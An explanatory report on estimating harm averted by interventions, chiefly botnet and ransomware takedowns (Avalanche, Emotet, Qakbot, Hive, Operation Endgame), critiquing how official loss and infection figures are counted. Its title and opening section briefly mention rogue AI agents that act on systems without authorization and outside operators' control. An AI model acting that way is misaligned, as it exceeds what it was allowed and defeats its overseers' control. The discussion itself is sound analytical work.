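# Estimating the harm averted by botnet takedowns, vaccination and responses to rogue AI

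## What "harm averted" means and why it has to be estimated

Harm averted is the harm people would have suffered if nobody had acted against a threat, minus the harm they still suffered. Health agencies estimate it for vaccines, and police forces claim it for operations against cybercrime. Nobody can measure it directly, because the first amount depends on events that never happened.

On 25 August 2023, the FBI began rerouting the traffic of computers infected with Qakbot, a malicious program, through its own servers and instructing the computers to uninstall it, according to government documents reported by the security news site Krebs on Security (2023). The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, reported over 700,000 infected computers, hundreds of millions of dollars in damage and about $8.6 million in seized cryptocurrency. None of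 these figures shows what the operation was worth, because they all describe things that had already happened.

People who respond to rogue AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on computers or accounts without authorization and outside their operators' control, face the same problem. Shutting down such an agent has visible downsides, such as interrupted work and lost service, but the benefit is harm that doesn't happen, which can't be observed directly.

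### Botnets, takedowns and sinkholes

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely as a group, usually without the owners noticing. *Zero Botnets*, a Council on Foreign Relations report by Healey and Knake (2018), describes how criminals use these networks. They send spam, and phishing emails that trick people into handing over passwords or money. They also carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of machines flood a website with traffic until ordinary visitors cannot get through. Some demand cryptocurrency to stop an attack. Others rent out their botnets, at a profit margin of over 70% according to Jim Lewis, a cybersecurity expert quoted in the report. Lewis also estimates that a botnet costing $60 a day can do as much as $720,000 of damage, so the criminals' finances are a poor guide to what their victims lose.

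Botnet operators also sell access to networks. Ransomware groups, which lock up an organization's files and demand payment for their return, first need a way into its network, and a botnet operator who already controls a computer there can install the ransomware for them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Conti, REvil, Black Basta and other groups used the Qakbot botnet in this way. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre says criminals also sell or give away access to home networks through BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of millions of devices, some of which were infected before anyone bought them.

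A takedown seizes, blocks or redirects the infrastructure criminals use to run a botnet or a similar service. According to Healey and Knake, the most effective takedowns target every part of the criminals' operation at once. Investigators use court orders to seize servers and web domains, police arrest the operators they can reach, software companies issue patches, and technical experts try to take over or delete the malware. An operator who keeps part of the infrastructure can often use it to recover the rest.

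Infected machines commonly look for their orders at particular domains. Defenders who take over such a domain can point it at a server of their own, called a sinkhole, which Shadowserver's *Sinkhole Event and HTTP Event Reports March 2022* (2022) describes as a benign listener. The machines then contact the defenders instead of the criminals, and the defenders can count them. In the 2016 operation against Avalanche, a platform for delivering malware and managing botnets, defenders blocked or redirected over 800,000 domains. Shadowserver's *Avalanche* (2016) warned that the victims' computers still carried the malware and were probably vulnerable to other kinds. The protection therefore lasts only while the defenders hold the domains, unless somebody cleans the machines, so anyone estimating its value has to assume how long it lasts.

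### The formula and its missing term

Write H0 for the harm without the action, H1 for the harm with it, and A for harm averted. Then:

A = H0 − H1

Both terms have to cover the same period and population and use the same unit, such as dollars, infections or deaths. The counterfactual is the course of events without the action, and the baseline is the estimated level of harm in it. Because the counterfactual didn't happen, there is no record of H0. H1 can at least in principle be taken from records, though these can be poor. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the Aftermath*, a study of police action against DDoS-for-hire websites, that victims largely underreport this kind of cheap, high-volume crime.

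Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He considers a unit u, such as a person, machine or classroom, with two possible responses, Yt(u) if it gets the treatment and Yc(u) if it does not. The effect of the treatment is the difference Yt(u) − Yc(u), but nobody can observe both values on the same unit. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one. If Y is harm and the treatment is a takedown, Yt is H1, Yc is H0, and A is Holland's effect with the sign reversed.

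Holland sees two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The first is to assume that the unit is stable. Someone who flicks a light switch is confident that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment earlier and nothing else has changed. Holland remarks that this confidence would be misplaced if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. The second is to give up on finding the effect on a single unit and estimate the average effect over many, by comparing units that got the treatment with units that did not.

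The second approach suits vaccination because there are millions of people and some of them go unvaccinated. It is less suited to botnet takedowns, which are few and varied. Healey and Knake counted only twenty-three partial or total takedowns in ten years, and the targets differed in size, purpose and ownership. An estimate for a single takedown therefore tends to rest on the assumption that harm would have continued much as before, even though activity in the criminal market appears to fluctuate.

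The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guidance on evaluation, defines the counterfactual as what would have happened without the policy, and advises officials that they may need to collect baseline data before they act. Investigators who start counting infections only on the day of a botnet takedown will have good data on H1 but very little from which to estimate H0.

*The Green Book 2026* (UK government, 2026), the companion guidance on appraising proposals, adds that "business as usual", its term for the outcome without the proposal, does not mean that everyone does nothing. Without a takedown, antivirus companies would still clean machines, owners would still replace old computers, and some gangs would break up over money. The guidance calls improvements that would have happened anyway "deadweight" and credits the action only with the remainder, "additionality". It warns that officials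 who overstate the costs and risks of business as usual make government action look too attractive.

### One outcome, three answers

A made-up example shows how much an estimate of harm averted depends on the baseline. Suppose a botnet causes $10 million of harm a month until police take it down. The operators rebuild, and the new botnet causes $5 million a month over the next twelve months. Nobody disputes that H1, the harm over those twelve months, is $60 million.

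| What would have happened without the takedown | H0 | H1 | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The botnet carries on at $10 million a month | $120 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| A new spam filter, introduced in the same month, halves the harm with or without the takedown | $60 million | $60 million | $0 |
| The operators, who were about to retire, stop after four months; in reality the takedown provoked them into rebuilding | $40 million | $60 million | −$20 million |

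Harm falls by half after the takedown in every row, so an analyst can't tell which row is correct by comparing harm before and after. She needs evidence about the spam filter and the operators' plans, which the crime figures don't include.

The bottom row may look contrived, but criminologists have a word for offenders who respond to punishment by offending more: defiance.

*Marked for Disruption* (2021) traced three malware delivery operations after attempts to take them down, and reported both defiance and displacement, the movement of harm elsewhere. These findings are a reason to allow for negative estimates of harm averted, though they don't prove that any takedown has done more harm than good.

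An intervention can avert harm even when the observed harm doesn't fall. Healey and Knake write that the FBI shut down some botnets after 2013, but that the number of botnets, the number of infected devices and the resulting harm did not measurably fall. The number of internet-connected devices was growing fast over the same years, and many of them were badly secured, so H0 was probably rising. If harm stayed level while H0 rose, some harm was averted, but the level alone doesn't show how much, or whether the takedowns were responsible.

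### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The figure investigators can most easily supply is the damage a botnet has already done, because victims have reported it or prosecutors have documented it. A takedown cannot avert that damage, so the figure helps the estimate only as evidence of how fast the botnet was doing harm. To work out that rate, the analyst also needs to know how many years the damage took to build up.

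Exposure is the number of machines or people within the threat's reach. It is a poor measure of harm because botnets typically hurt third parties rather than the systems they infect, as Healey and Knake point out. Many owners barely notice the infection, while a small part of a botnet can do great damage. In 2016, criminals used a fraction of the machines they controlled to knock the internet company Dyn offline, and with it Twitter, Netflix and PayPal. Exposure is also hard to count. Vu and colleagues, who used internet addresses to tell visitors apart, caution that one person may appear under several addresses and that several devices may share one.

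Gross harm averted is the harm that the target itself would have gone on to cause, less whatever it still causes. Net harm averted takes away two further amounts:

net harm averted = gross harm averted − displaced harm − collateral cost

In the top row of the table, the seized botnet would have caused $120 million of harm without the seizure and caused none after it, so the gross figure is $120 million. The rebuilt botnet caused $60 million of harm, which is displaced harm. If the seizure also cost innocent businesses $5 million, the net figure is $55 million. Police could truthfully announce $120 million while an auditor reported $55 million. The table's value for A lies between these figures because H1 includes the harm from the rebuilt botnet but not the businesses' losses.

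Collateral cost is loss that the action imposes on people who were not its target. For example, shutting down a hosting company that knowingly shelters criminals would also hurt its legitimate customers. Such companies almost always have some, drawn by the low prices, so Healey and Knake argue against shutting them down outright.

Displacement takes more forms than the rebuilding in the example. Guerette, in *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion*, lists shifts in place, time, target, tactics and type of offence, and sometimes a sixth, in which new offenders replace the old. For a botnet these might mean victims in another country, a pause of a few months, a new strain of malware, a move from ransomware to bank fraud, or a rival gang that takes over the customers. He also quotes a police officer who did not mind offenders moving on, so long as they left his jurisdiction. An official appraisal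 can also leave out displaced harm, depending on whose harm it counts. The UK government's appraisal guidance generally limits the count to UK residents, so it would exclude harm that a takedown pushed from Britain to Brazil, as well as any harm that the takedown averted in Brazil.

The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which an action also reduces crime it didn't target. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the example of a project against commercial burglary that also reduces shoplifting. The formula needs an added term for diffusion, and the net figure is larger than the gross one when diffusion outweighs displacement and collateral harm.

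Studies of offline crime have usually found little displacement. Of 33 studies in a 1993 review cited by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 91% found little or none, and a 1994 review of 55 studies found none at all in 40% of them. It is doubtful that these findings apply to botnets, because a burglar has to travel to a new neighbourhood, whereas the operators of a seized service may need only a new domain and a spare server. After a group of companies shut down the Kelihos.B botnet, a very similar one replaced it in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013). But a service that returns quickly may not recover fully. When DDoS-for-hire sites came back under new domains after police seized the old ones, Vu and colleagues found that they drew 80 to 90% less traffic, although some of the missing customers may have gone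 to competitors.

### Three ways to estimate it

Analysts have three main ways to estimate A. They can count the victims the action rescued and add up what each would otherwise have lost. They can project the trend in harm from before the action and compare the projection with what happened afterwards. Or they can build a model of how the harm spreads, fit it to the recorded data, and run it again without the action.

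## What the official figures for Avalanche, Emotet and Qakbot measure

An analyst estimating the harm averted by a botnet takedown will probably start with what police and prosecutors announced on the day. U.S. prosecutors gave the same figure, hundreds of millions of dollars, for the damage done by each of Avalanche, Emotet and Qakbot. The takedowns came years apart and the criminals ran different kinds of business, so the figure is safer to read as an order of magnitude than as a measurement.

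### Avalanche, 2016

Avalanche's operators rented out infrastructure to other criminals, who used it to run malware and to recruit money mules, people who launder stolen money by buying goods with it. German police began investigating in 2012, after ransomware locked many computers. INTERPOL's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016) reports that on 30 November 2016 police seized 39 servers, searched 37 premises and arrested five people in an operation involving 30 countries. Complaints to hosting companies took another 221 servers offline.

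The most striking figure for Avalanche was the 800,000 domains that defenders seized, blocked or sinkholed. Avalanche's malware computed new domain names by formula, so the criminals could regain contact with infected machines by registering any upcoming name. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018) reports that researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute worked out every name the malware might use in the following year, 832,000 in total, and that defenders had to deal with all of them. The figure therefore measures the number of names the formulas generated and the work of blocking them. It would have doubled if the criminals had set the malware to generate twice as many names, even if the number of victims had stayed the same.

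The damage figures are harder to interpret. German authorities linked over 1,300 crimes to Avalanche, with losses of more than €6 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Cybercrime network Avalanche brought down by global operation*. That is about €4,600 a crime. AFP's *Global police smash huge online crime network* (2016) describes the €6 million as reported losses from attacks on online banking, so the figure excludes unreported losses and, apparently, ransoms paid to recover files. The worldwide total is at least thirty times larger than the German figure. The U.S. Department of Justice said in *Avalanche Network Dismantled in International Cyber Operation* that exact calculations were difficult because so many families of malware ran on the network, but it did not explain how the total was calculated.

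Avalanche's operators had been in business for eight years, so it is reasonable to assume that they would have carried on for a while without the takedown. There is better evidence on this than for most botnets, because German police gave a researcher access to the data they had gathered. Miedema (2022), in *Behind the Botnet*, found that the operators kept backups, monitored their bots and had enough redundancy to resolve threats quickly.

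Miedema also found that they earned an average of only about $7,500 a month, from 59 customers. At that rate, they would have taken in about $720,000 over the eight years, which is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions in losses. Most of the criminal profit presumably went to the customers, who could look for another host. The harm averted by the takedown depends heavily on how easily the customers found one, and the announcements contain no figures on that.

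### What the sinkhole counted

INTERPOL's announcement gave 500,000 infected computers a day as both a minimum ("at least 500,000") and a maximum ("as many as 500,000"). Shadowserver's sinkholes then recorded about 100,000 internet addresses a day in the first year, and the count rose steeply over the next two years.

| Date | Addresses a day | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, from November 2016 | about 100,000 | Defenders sinkhole Avalanche's domains |
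| Year 2, from November 2017 | about 1.3 million | They add the Andromeda botnet |
| August 2018 | over 2 million | They buy one more Andromeda domain |
| Year 3, from December 2018 | about 1.6 million | They renew the operation |

The figures in the middle column rose because defenders were counting more of the existing infections, so the rise doesn't show that the takedown failed. Defenders had left Andromeda, a botnet that infected over a million computers a month, out of the 2016 operation so that investigators could keep working on it. When police moved against it in November 2017 and arrested a suspect in Belarus, about 2 million addresses contacted the new sinkholes within 48 hours, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017). The figure jumped in August 2018 because defenders bought a single .ru domain they had been unable to acquire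 earlier, which revealed machines that had been infected all along.

Even the year-two figure is uncertain, because the 2018 Shadowserver post gives about 1.3 million addresses a day in its list of statistics but 2.5 million in its main text. The lower figure may be for a typical day and the higher one for an early peak.

These differences affect any estimate of averted harm that multiplies the count by a loss per machine. Suppose Avalanche did $200 million of damage, the least that "hundreds of millions" can mean, over seven years, with 500,000 machines infected on any given day. The loss is then about 16 cents per machine per day. If the takedown protected 500,000 machines for a year, it averted about $29 million. Using the sinkhole's first-year count of 100,000 gives under $6 million, and using the year-three count of 1.6 million gives over $90 million. The last estimate is clearly wrong,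 because most of those machines belonged to Andromeda and the $200 million did not include its victims, but a reader could easily make this mistake with a chart labelled "Avalanche".

The sinkhole data do show how long the protection had to last, which an estimate needs. A year after the takedown, 55% of the computers originally infected were still infected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Police Dismantle Andromeda Botnet*. Defenders therefore had to secure about 850,000 new domains each year. In the third year they could not get German court orders and relied on American ones. The protection would have lapsed without this work, so an analyst should credit each year's harm averted to that year's renewal as well as to the original raid.

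### Why addresses are not machines

A sinkhole records IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections on the internet. Internet providers often give a customer a new address every few days or even daily, and a machine whose address changes looks like a new machine. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, by Böck, Levin and colleagues, explains how large this error gets and how to correct it.

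Suppose a provider changes each customer's address every d days, and defenders record addresses for T days. A machine that stays infected and online throughout will appear under 1 + T/d addresses on average. With a daily change and a week of recording that makes eight, because the week usually starts and ends partway through an address. To get from addresses back to machines, divide by this number:

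machines = addresses × d / (d + T)

Böck and colleagues apply this correction separately to each provider's network, using data on how long its customers keep an address. They first tested it on measuring devices that volunteers host around the world. Each device has a permanent identity, so they knew the true number of devices. Counting addresses gave 1.14 times the true number over one day, about twice the true number over a week and 5.12 times over 28 days. The corrected estimate was between 91% and 98% of the true number.

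They then turned to two real botnets, Hajime and Mirai:

| | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajime: addresses | 4,592 | 11,290 | 33,496 |
| Hajime: estimated machines | 4,108 | 5,930 | 7,269 |
| Mirai: addresses | 3,387 | 11,396 | 37,389 |
| Mirai: estimated machines | 2,980 | 5,769 | 8,654 |

Counting addresses overstates the number of machines by about 12% for Hajime and 14% for Mirai over a single day, which is tolerable for most purposes, but by 361% and 332% over 28 days. These percentages are less certain than the ones from the volunteers' devices, because nobody knows the true size of either botnet and the counts had to be compared with the researchers' own estimates. They also cover only networks with enough data on address changes, which held 1.5% of the Hajime addresses and 3.9% of the Mirai ones.

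A sinkhole can also undercount, because it counts ten infected computers behind one shared office address as a single machine. Böck and colleagues know of no general way to correct for this. The formula also gives too low a number when machines are infected only briefly, because they don't have time to go through many addresses.

Recent announcements still mix counts of infected machines with counts of IP addresses. *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the Sality botnet, which authorities disrupted on 31 August 2026, had up to one million infected machines at its peak and had been linked to over 11 million IP addresses to date. Part of that gap reflects real turnover, as owners cleaned old machines and criminals infected new ones, but the number of victims could still be far below 11 million.

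### Emotet, 2021

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and became a service that broke into computers and sold the access to other criminals. In January 2021, police from several countries got into its servers and replaced the malware there with their own file. Infected computers downloaded the file during a scheduled update, which cut them off from the operators. Ukrainian police also raided an apartment and arrested two people, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* (2021).

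The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned at the time that TrickBot and Qakbot were still active on some of these machines and often led to ransomware. Harm that started with Emotet could therefore continue after the takedown, and it counts toward H1, the harm that still occurred.

The headline of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* states that Emotet infected more than 1.6 million computers. But according to the text below it, investigators identified the IP addresses of about 1.6 million computers that "appear to have been infected" between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021. That period of nine and a half months is ten times as long as the longest in Böck's tables. If every machine had stayed infected throughout and changed address once a month, 1.6 million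 addresses would correspond to only about 150,000 machines. The real number is probably higher, because machines came and went and because many of Emotet's victims were organizations whose computers may have shared an address. Emotet's servers may also have held a separate identifier for each machine, which would have let investigators count machines instead of addresses. The Department did not explain how it derived the number of computers from the addresses.

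The American figures in the same release don't fit together well either. It gives 45,000 infected computers in the United States, but the acting deputy attorney general, John Carlin, spoke of "hundreds of thousands". Both could be right if he meant Emotet's whole history and the lower figure covers only the nine and a half months.

Estimates of the damage differ even more. U.S. authorities put it at hundreds of millions of dollars worldwide, and Ukrainian police at $2.5 billion, a figure that ASIS International took from *WIRED*. The Ukrainian figure may include losses from ransomware attacks that followed Emotet infections, but we can't tell without a published method.

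The remaining figure, up to $1 million per incident, is what U.S. state and local governments had paid to clean up infections, according to a 2018 government estimate made more than two years before the takedown. Multiplying it by the number of infected computers would give a meaningless total, because it is a maximum rather than an average and one incident may involve a whole network. It also isn't a reliable maximum, since the Department's own example, a North Carolina school district infected in 2017, lost over $1.4 million and was without its network for about two weeks.

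A researcher who took part in the operation told *WIRED* that the team had taken all of Emotet's backups and that recovery would be very hard. Emotet was back by November 2021, after about ten months out of action, when the TrickBot botnet began installing it on computers. If the damage had built up evenly since 2014 and stopped completely during those ten months, the takedown averted about $24 million based on a total of $200 million, or about $300 million based on the Ukrainian total. Both estimates also assume that no other criminals stepped in while Emotet was gone.

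### Qakbot, 2023

The official figures for the FBI's August 2023 operation against Qakbot come closest of the three takedowns to what an analyst needs, because one of them covers a specific, recent period. The U.S. Department of Justice found evidence that between October 2021 and April 2023, Qakbot's administrators received fees corresponding to about $58 million in ransoms.

That is roughly $3.2 million a month over about 18 months. This monthly rate is a natural starting point for a baseline, and it can help in calculating whether such an operation pays for itself. But it counts only ransoms that victims paid and that investigators could connect to Qakbot's fees. It leaves out paying victims' lost business and repairs, and a hospital that refused to pay and spent months rebuilding its systems would add nothing to it.

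Accounts of the takedown soon dropped this distinction. At the press conference, Krebs on Security reported, U.S. attorney Martin Estrada described 40 ransomware attacks that had caused victims more than $58 million in losses. CyberScoop's *FBI, DOJ disrupt massive Qakbot botnet* (2023) rounded this to "nearly $60 million in losses from victims around the world". A reader of either article would reasonably take the figure for the full cost of the attacks, which was almost certainly much higher.

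The older total of hundreds of millions of dollars is no substitute, because it covers about sixteen years, starting when Qakbot appeared in about 2007, and could mean anything from $12 million to about $60 million a year. Ransoms alone came to nearly $39 million a year in the latest period. The group began by stealing from bank accounts and later moved into supplying ransomware gangs, so an average over Qakbot's lifetime mixes the two businesses.

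The 700,000 computers were infected over the year before the takedown, according to Krebs on Security, and the FBI removed the malware from tens of thousands of them. On those figures, fewer than one in seven received the uninstaller. Others may already have been clean by August 2023, or offline. An estimate of averted harm needs the number infected at the time of the takedown, plus those the criminals would have infected later. The total infected over a botnet's lifetime can be far larger than the number infected when it is shut down. SocksEscort, a criminal network that authorities shut down in 2026, had infected 369,000 devices over about 16 years but contained only about 8,000 routers in February of that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026).

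The Department planned to make the seized cryptocurrency available to victims, which would compensate them for past harm. The seizure could avert future harm only indirectly, by leaving the group less money to rebuild.

The FBI had made no arrests when it announced the operation, so there was good reason to expect the operators to rebuild Qakbot. In the meantime, ransomware gangs could switch to other loaders (programs that bring in other malware), which were still available. The security firm Reliaquest had found that Qakbot made up nearly a third of the loaders it observed in the first half of 2023.

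Qakbot reappeared in phishing emails in December 2023. In May 2025 U.S. prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian they accuse of leading the group, and alleged that he and his associates kept attacking companies by other means after the takedown. If so, some of the harm continued through new methods and would not be included in a count of Qakbot infections.

Donald Alway, who headed the FBI's Los Angeles office, said the Qakbot operation would prevent an "untold number" of cyberattacks. That is the closest any official announcement of the three takedowns comes to an estimate of harm averted.

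### How loss totals go wrong

Florêncio and Herley (2016) argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that a survey of victims, which an analyst might use to get a more precise figure than "hundreds of millions", can produce a misleading one. A typical survey asks a sample of people how much they lost, then multiplies the average by the population. In a sample of 1,000, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 raises the average by $50, which adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million.

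A 2006 survey of identity theft by the U.S. Federal Trade Commission had about 5,000 respondents. Analysts threw out two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it contradicted the record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the national total, making it about three times as large.

A bigger sample would help less than one might expect, because losses are so concentrated. Among complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that involved a loss and were referred to law enforcement, the average loss was $5,580 and the median only $575. Florêncio and Herley calculate that, under a standard model of unequal distributions, a gap that wide means the top 1% of victims bear 78% of the losses. Even a perfectly representative survey will therefore include very few of the victims whose losses make up most of the total.

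Mistakes in survey answers push the total up rather than cancelling out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how far someone can exaggerate. Victims may also be more likely to respond. If half of them respond but only a tenth of everybody else does, the survey will contain five times too many victims.

The prosecutors in the botnet cases may have added up case files instead of using a survey, in which case these criticisms don't apply directly. Germany's €6 million is a sum of reported losses and is probably too low. But someone still had to extrapolate from documented cases to a worldwide total, and that carries the same risk, particularly if the known victims are the ones who lost enough to call the police.

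When a few large losses make up much of the total, the total is hard to interpret even if every loss is recorded correctly. Qakbot's 40 ransomware attacks brought in an average of about $1.45 million each in ransoms. With so few attacks, one very large payment could change a year's total substantially, and harm could fall sharply after a takedown just because no big company happened to be hit. Surveys of cybercrime should at least report the median next to the average, so that readers can see how much depends on a few cases, but most of the surveys Florêncio and Herley looked at did not.

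### Operation Endgame, November 2026

Police announcements have become more detailed since 2016, but they still measure much the same things. In November 2026, police in nine countries acted against Gootloader, which installs other malware; CastleRAT, which gives criminals remote control of a computer; and StealC, which steals passwords. This was the latest round of Operation Endgame, a campaign that began in 2024. The police took control of 235 servers and 257 domains, cleaned 681 infected websites and recovered more than 6 million stolen logins, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026).

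The numbers of servers, domains and websites measure how much work the police did. Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* reports, citing the U.S. Department of Justice, that ransomware attacks linked to Gootloader hit at least 44 American victims and caused about $28.8 million in losses. Like Qakbot's $58 million, this figure is based on identifiable attacks, and it is more useful than another "hundreds of millions". But it measures past damage, apparently since 2018, so it gives only a rough idea of what Gootloader would have done next.

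The counts of infected machines are also hard to reconcile. The same magazine, again citing the Department of Justice, reports that Gootloader has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* (2026) reports that German investigators spoke of millions. "At least 25,000" doesn't strictly contradict "millions", but an estimate that multiplied a loss per machine by the number of machines would be at least eighty times larger with the German figure.

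The benefit of a takedown can be short-lived. Police acted against StealC in June 2026, but its operators adapted their infrastructure and started up again, and by November police were seizing another 102 servers. An estimate that credited the June operation with a full year of averted harm would have needed revision within five months.

The number of stolen logins is the figure most closely connected to future harm, because owners who hear about the theft can change their passwords before anyone uses them. About 6.4 million logins came from just over 40,000 victims, or roughly 160 each, so counting logins greatly overstates the number of victims at risk. The suspects had also been selling logins, and some buyers may already have used them. To estimate the averted harm, an analyst would need to know how many of the passwords still worked, how many owners changed them after a warning, and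 what criminals would otherwise have taken from those accounts.

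## Counting rescued victims: the Hive ransomware operation

Counting rescued victims and adding up what each would have lost is the most direct way to estimate averted harm, because the analyst doesn't need to guess how long a criminal operation would have survived. For ransomware, she adds up the following product across all the victims who got help:

averted payment = chance the victim would have paid × amount the victim would have paid

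Investigators can count the victims, but they still have to estimate both terms on the right. The FBI's operation against the Hive ransomware group, from July 2022 to January 2023, is a good test of the method because agents could see every victim.

### Inside Hive's control panel

Hive leased its ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, who broke into networks, copied data and encrypted the files. They then demanded money for a decryption key and for a promise not to publish the data. The U.S. attorney general said in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive* that the group had targeted more than 1,500 victims since June 2021 and extorted over $100 million in its first year. Justin Crenshaw, the FBI supervisor on the case, said on the American Hospital Association's *Hacking the Hackers* podcast that more than 100 of the American victims were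 hospitals or other healthcare providers.

In late July 2022, FBI agents from Tampa got into the control panel that Hive's members used. Bryan Smith, an FBI section chief, said in The Record's *Knocking down Hive* (2023) that the agents then behaved much like an affiliate and generated decryption keys. They didn't know whether their access would last an hour or a week, so they first made keys for all the existing victims. When their access continued, they kept making keys for new victims as Hive attacked them.

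The agents gave over 300 decryption keys to organizations under attack and about 1,000 to earlier victims. In a few cases they spotted a break-in before the affiliate had encrypted anything, and told the victim what to look for so it could remove Hive from its network.

The agents asked victims to keep quiet about the keys, because Hive would have shut the agents out if it had noticed their access. Crenshaw described a European hospital whose systems were almost completely down. The FBI gave the hospital a key before it had begun negotiating, and the hospital was running again almost the same day. On 25 January 2023 the FBI seized two of Hive's servers in Los Angeles and took over its websites.

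Access to the panel solved the problem of unreported attacks, which distorts most counts of cybercrime. Smith said only 20 to 25% of Hive's victims had reported the attack, so a count based on police reports would have missed at least three-quarters of them.

But the secrecy also allowed Hive to go on attacking people for six months while the FBI watched. Garland mentioned a victim in Florida hit about 15 days before his speech. If the FBI had seized the servers in July, some of the 300 might never have needed a key, though the affiliates could have attacked them with other ransomware. The FBI's estimate of averted harm is relative to doing nothing, so it can't show whether an earlier seizure would have been better. Critics had faulted the bureau for an earlier delay, when it waited several weeks to help victims of a 2021 attack on the software company Kaseya unlock their networks (Tucker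 and Bajak, 2023).

### Testing the $130 million

Garland said the operation had helped to prevent about $130 million in ransom payments. He gave three examples: a Texas school district that avoided paying $5 million, a Louisiana hospital that avoided $3 million, and a food services company that avoided $10 million. Those three, about 1% of the victims, account for $18 million, or 14% of the total.

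Neither Garland nor Smith explained how the FBI reached the total, but it appears to be the sum of Hive's demands. The headline of the Justice Department's press release, which Lawfare (2023) reproduced, refers to "Ransom Demands", and another department notice refers to "$130 million in ransom demanded". The deputy attorney general, however, spoke of payments. If the total is the sum of the demands, the FBI assumed that every victim would have paid in full.

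Hive's earlier record suggests that the FBI's total overstates what the 300 rescued victims would have paid. Hive attacked about 1,200 others before the FBI arrived, roughly 1,100 of them in its first year if it attacked at a steady pace. It took about $100 million from those 1,100, an average of $90,000 each, including those who paid nothing. At that rate, the 300 would have paid about $27 million. The FBI's total implies $430,000 each, almost five times Hive's earlier average.

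A second check uses how often and how much other ransomware victims pay. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, quotes an incident response firm as saying that around 30% of negotiations end in payment. It also reports a 53% gap between the amounts demanded and paid in late 2024. Applying both figures to $130 million gives about $18 million. That is probably too low for 2022, because victims have become less willing to pay since then.

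Reports from American financial institutions suggest a higher number. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the U.S. Treasury's financial crime bureau, lists 77 Hive incidents worth about $96.3 million. If nearly all of that came from the seven months of 2022 before the FBI began giving victims keys, Hive was taking almost $14 million a month, and another six months at that rate would have brought in about $83 million. The reports include attempted payments as well as completed ones, which raises the figure, but they omit any payment that no institution noticed.

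So about $20 million to $80 million looks like a more realistic estimate of the ransom payments averted, with $130 million close to the upper limit.

### Harm the FBI didn't count

Like the $58 million for Qakbot, the $130 million covers only ransoms. Smith called it "very conservative" because lawyers and incident response firms can cost more than the ransom. The casino company MGM refused to pay a different group that attacked it in 2023, and put its losses at over $100 million. The estimate also leaves out harm that is hard to express in dollars. The European hospital told the FBI that getting its key quickly had probably saved lives.

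Adding the whole cost of recovery to the total would overstate the harm averted, though, because a victim with a key still has to find out how the attackers got in and what they took. The key also doesn't protect stolen data, so some victims may have paid Hive anyway to keep it private. If the FBI counted their ransoms as averted, the total is too high for that reason as well.

Adding up demands works especially badly for the organizations that the FBI warned before encryption. They benefited most, but Hive hadn't yet sent them a demand, so the total may not include them at all. For the 1,000 earlier victims, the total overstates the benefit, because many had presumably paid, rebuilt their systems or given up on the files by the time their keys arrived. The keys could still recover some lost data, but not ransoms already paid.

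The $130 million also leaves out attacks that affiliates never launched. The FBI wanted to cut Hive's revenue until the business was no longer viable, and some affiliates may have given up or slowed down. Others could easily have switched to other ransomware. The Record reported that Chainalysis compared affiliates to taxi drivers who use both Uber and Lyft, and cited one attacker who had used Hive, Conti, Ryuk and BlackCat. Crenshaw acknowledged that the people behind Hive could still develop or use other ransomware. If an affiliate switched in August 2022 because his Hive victims had stopped paying, the harm he then caused with other ransomware should be subtracted from the total as displaced harm.

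### Chainalysis's estimate for all ransomware

Chainalysis tried to measure these wider effects by counting payments to every ransomware group. *The 2024 Crypto Crime Report* (2024) put them at $290.35 million during the six months of the infiltration. Chainalysis's statistical models, based on how attackers behaved in the months before and after, had predicted $500.7 million. It concluded that the operation may have averted at least the difference, $210.4 million.

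This estimate compares trends rather than counting victims, and its weak point is the $500.7 million, which comes to about $83 million a month. But Chainalysis at the time put total payments for all of 2022 at $567 million. If payments came in evenly during the infiltration, they ran at about $48 million a month, which leaves about $46 million a month for the part of 2022 before the FBI got in. Payments were therefore already low when the operation started, and they didn't fall further.

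The model's figure of $83 million a month must come largely from data for 2021 or 2023, when gangs collected much more. The estimate of $210.4 million therefore depends on the assumption that payments would have jumped in the summer of 2022 if the FBI had not intervened. That is possible, since payments did jump in 2023, but the report doesn't say which months the model used or how they were weighted.

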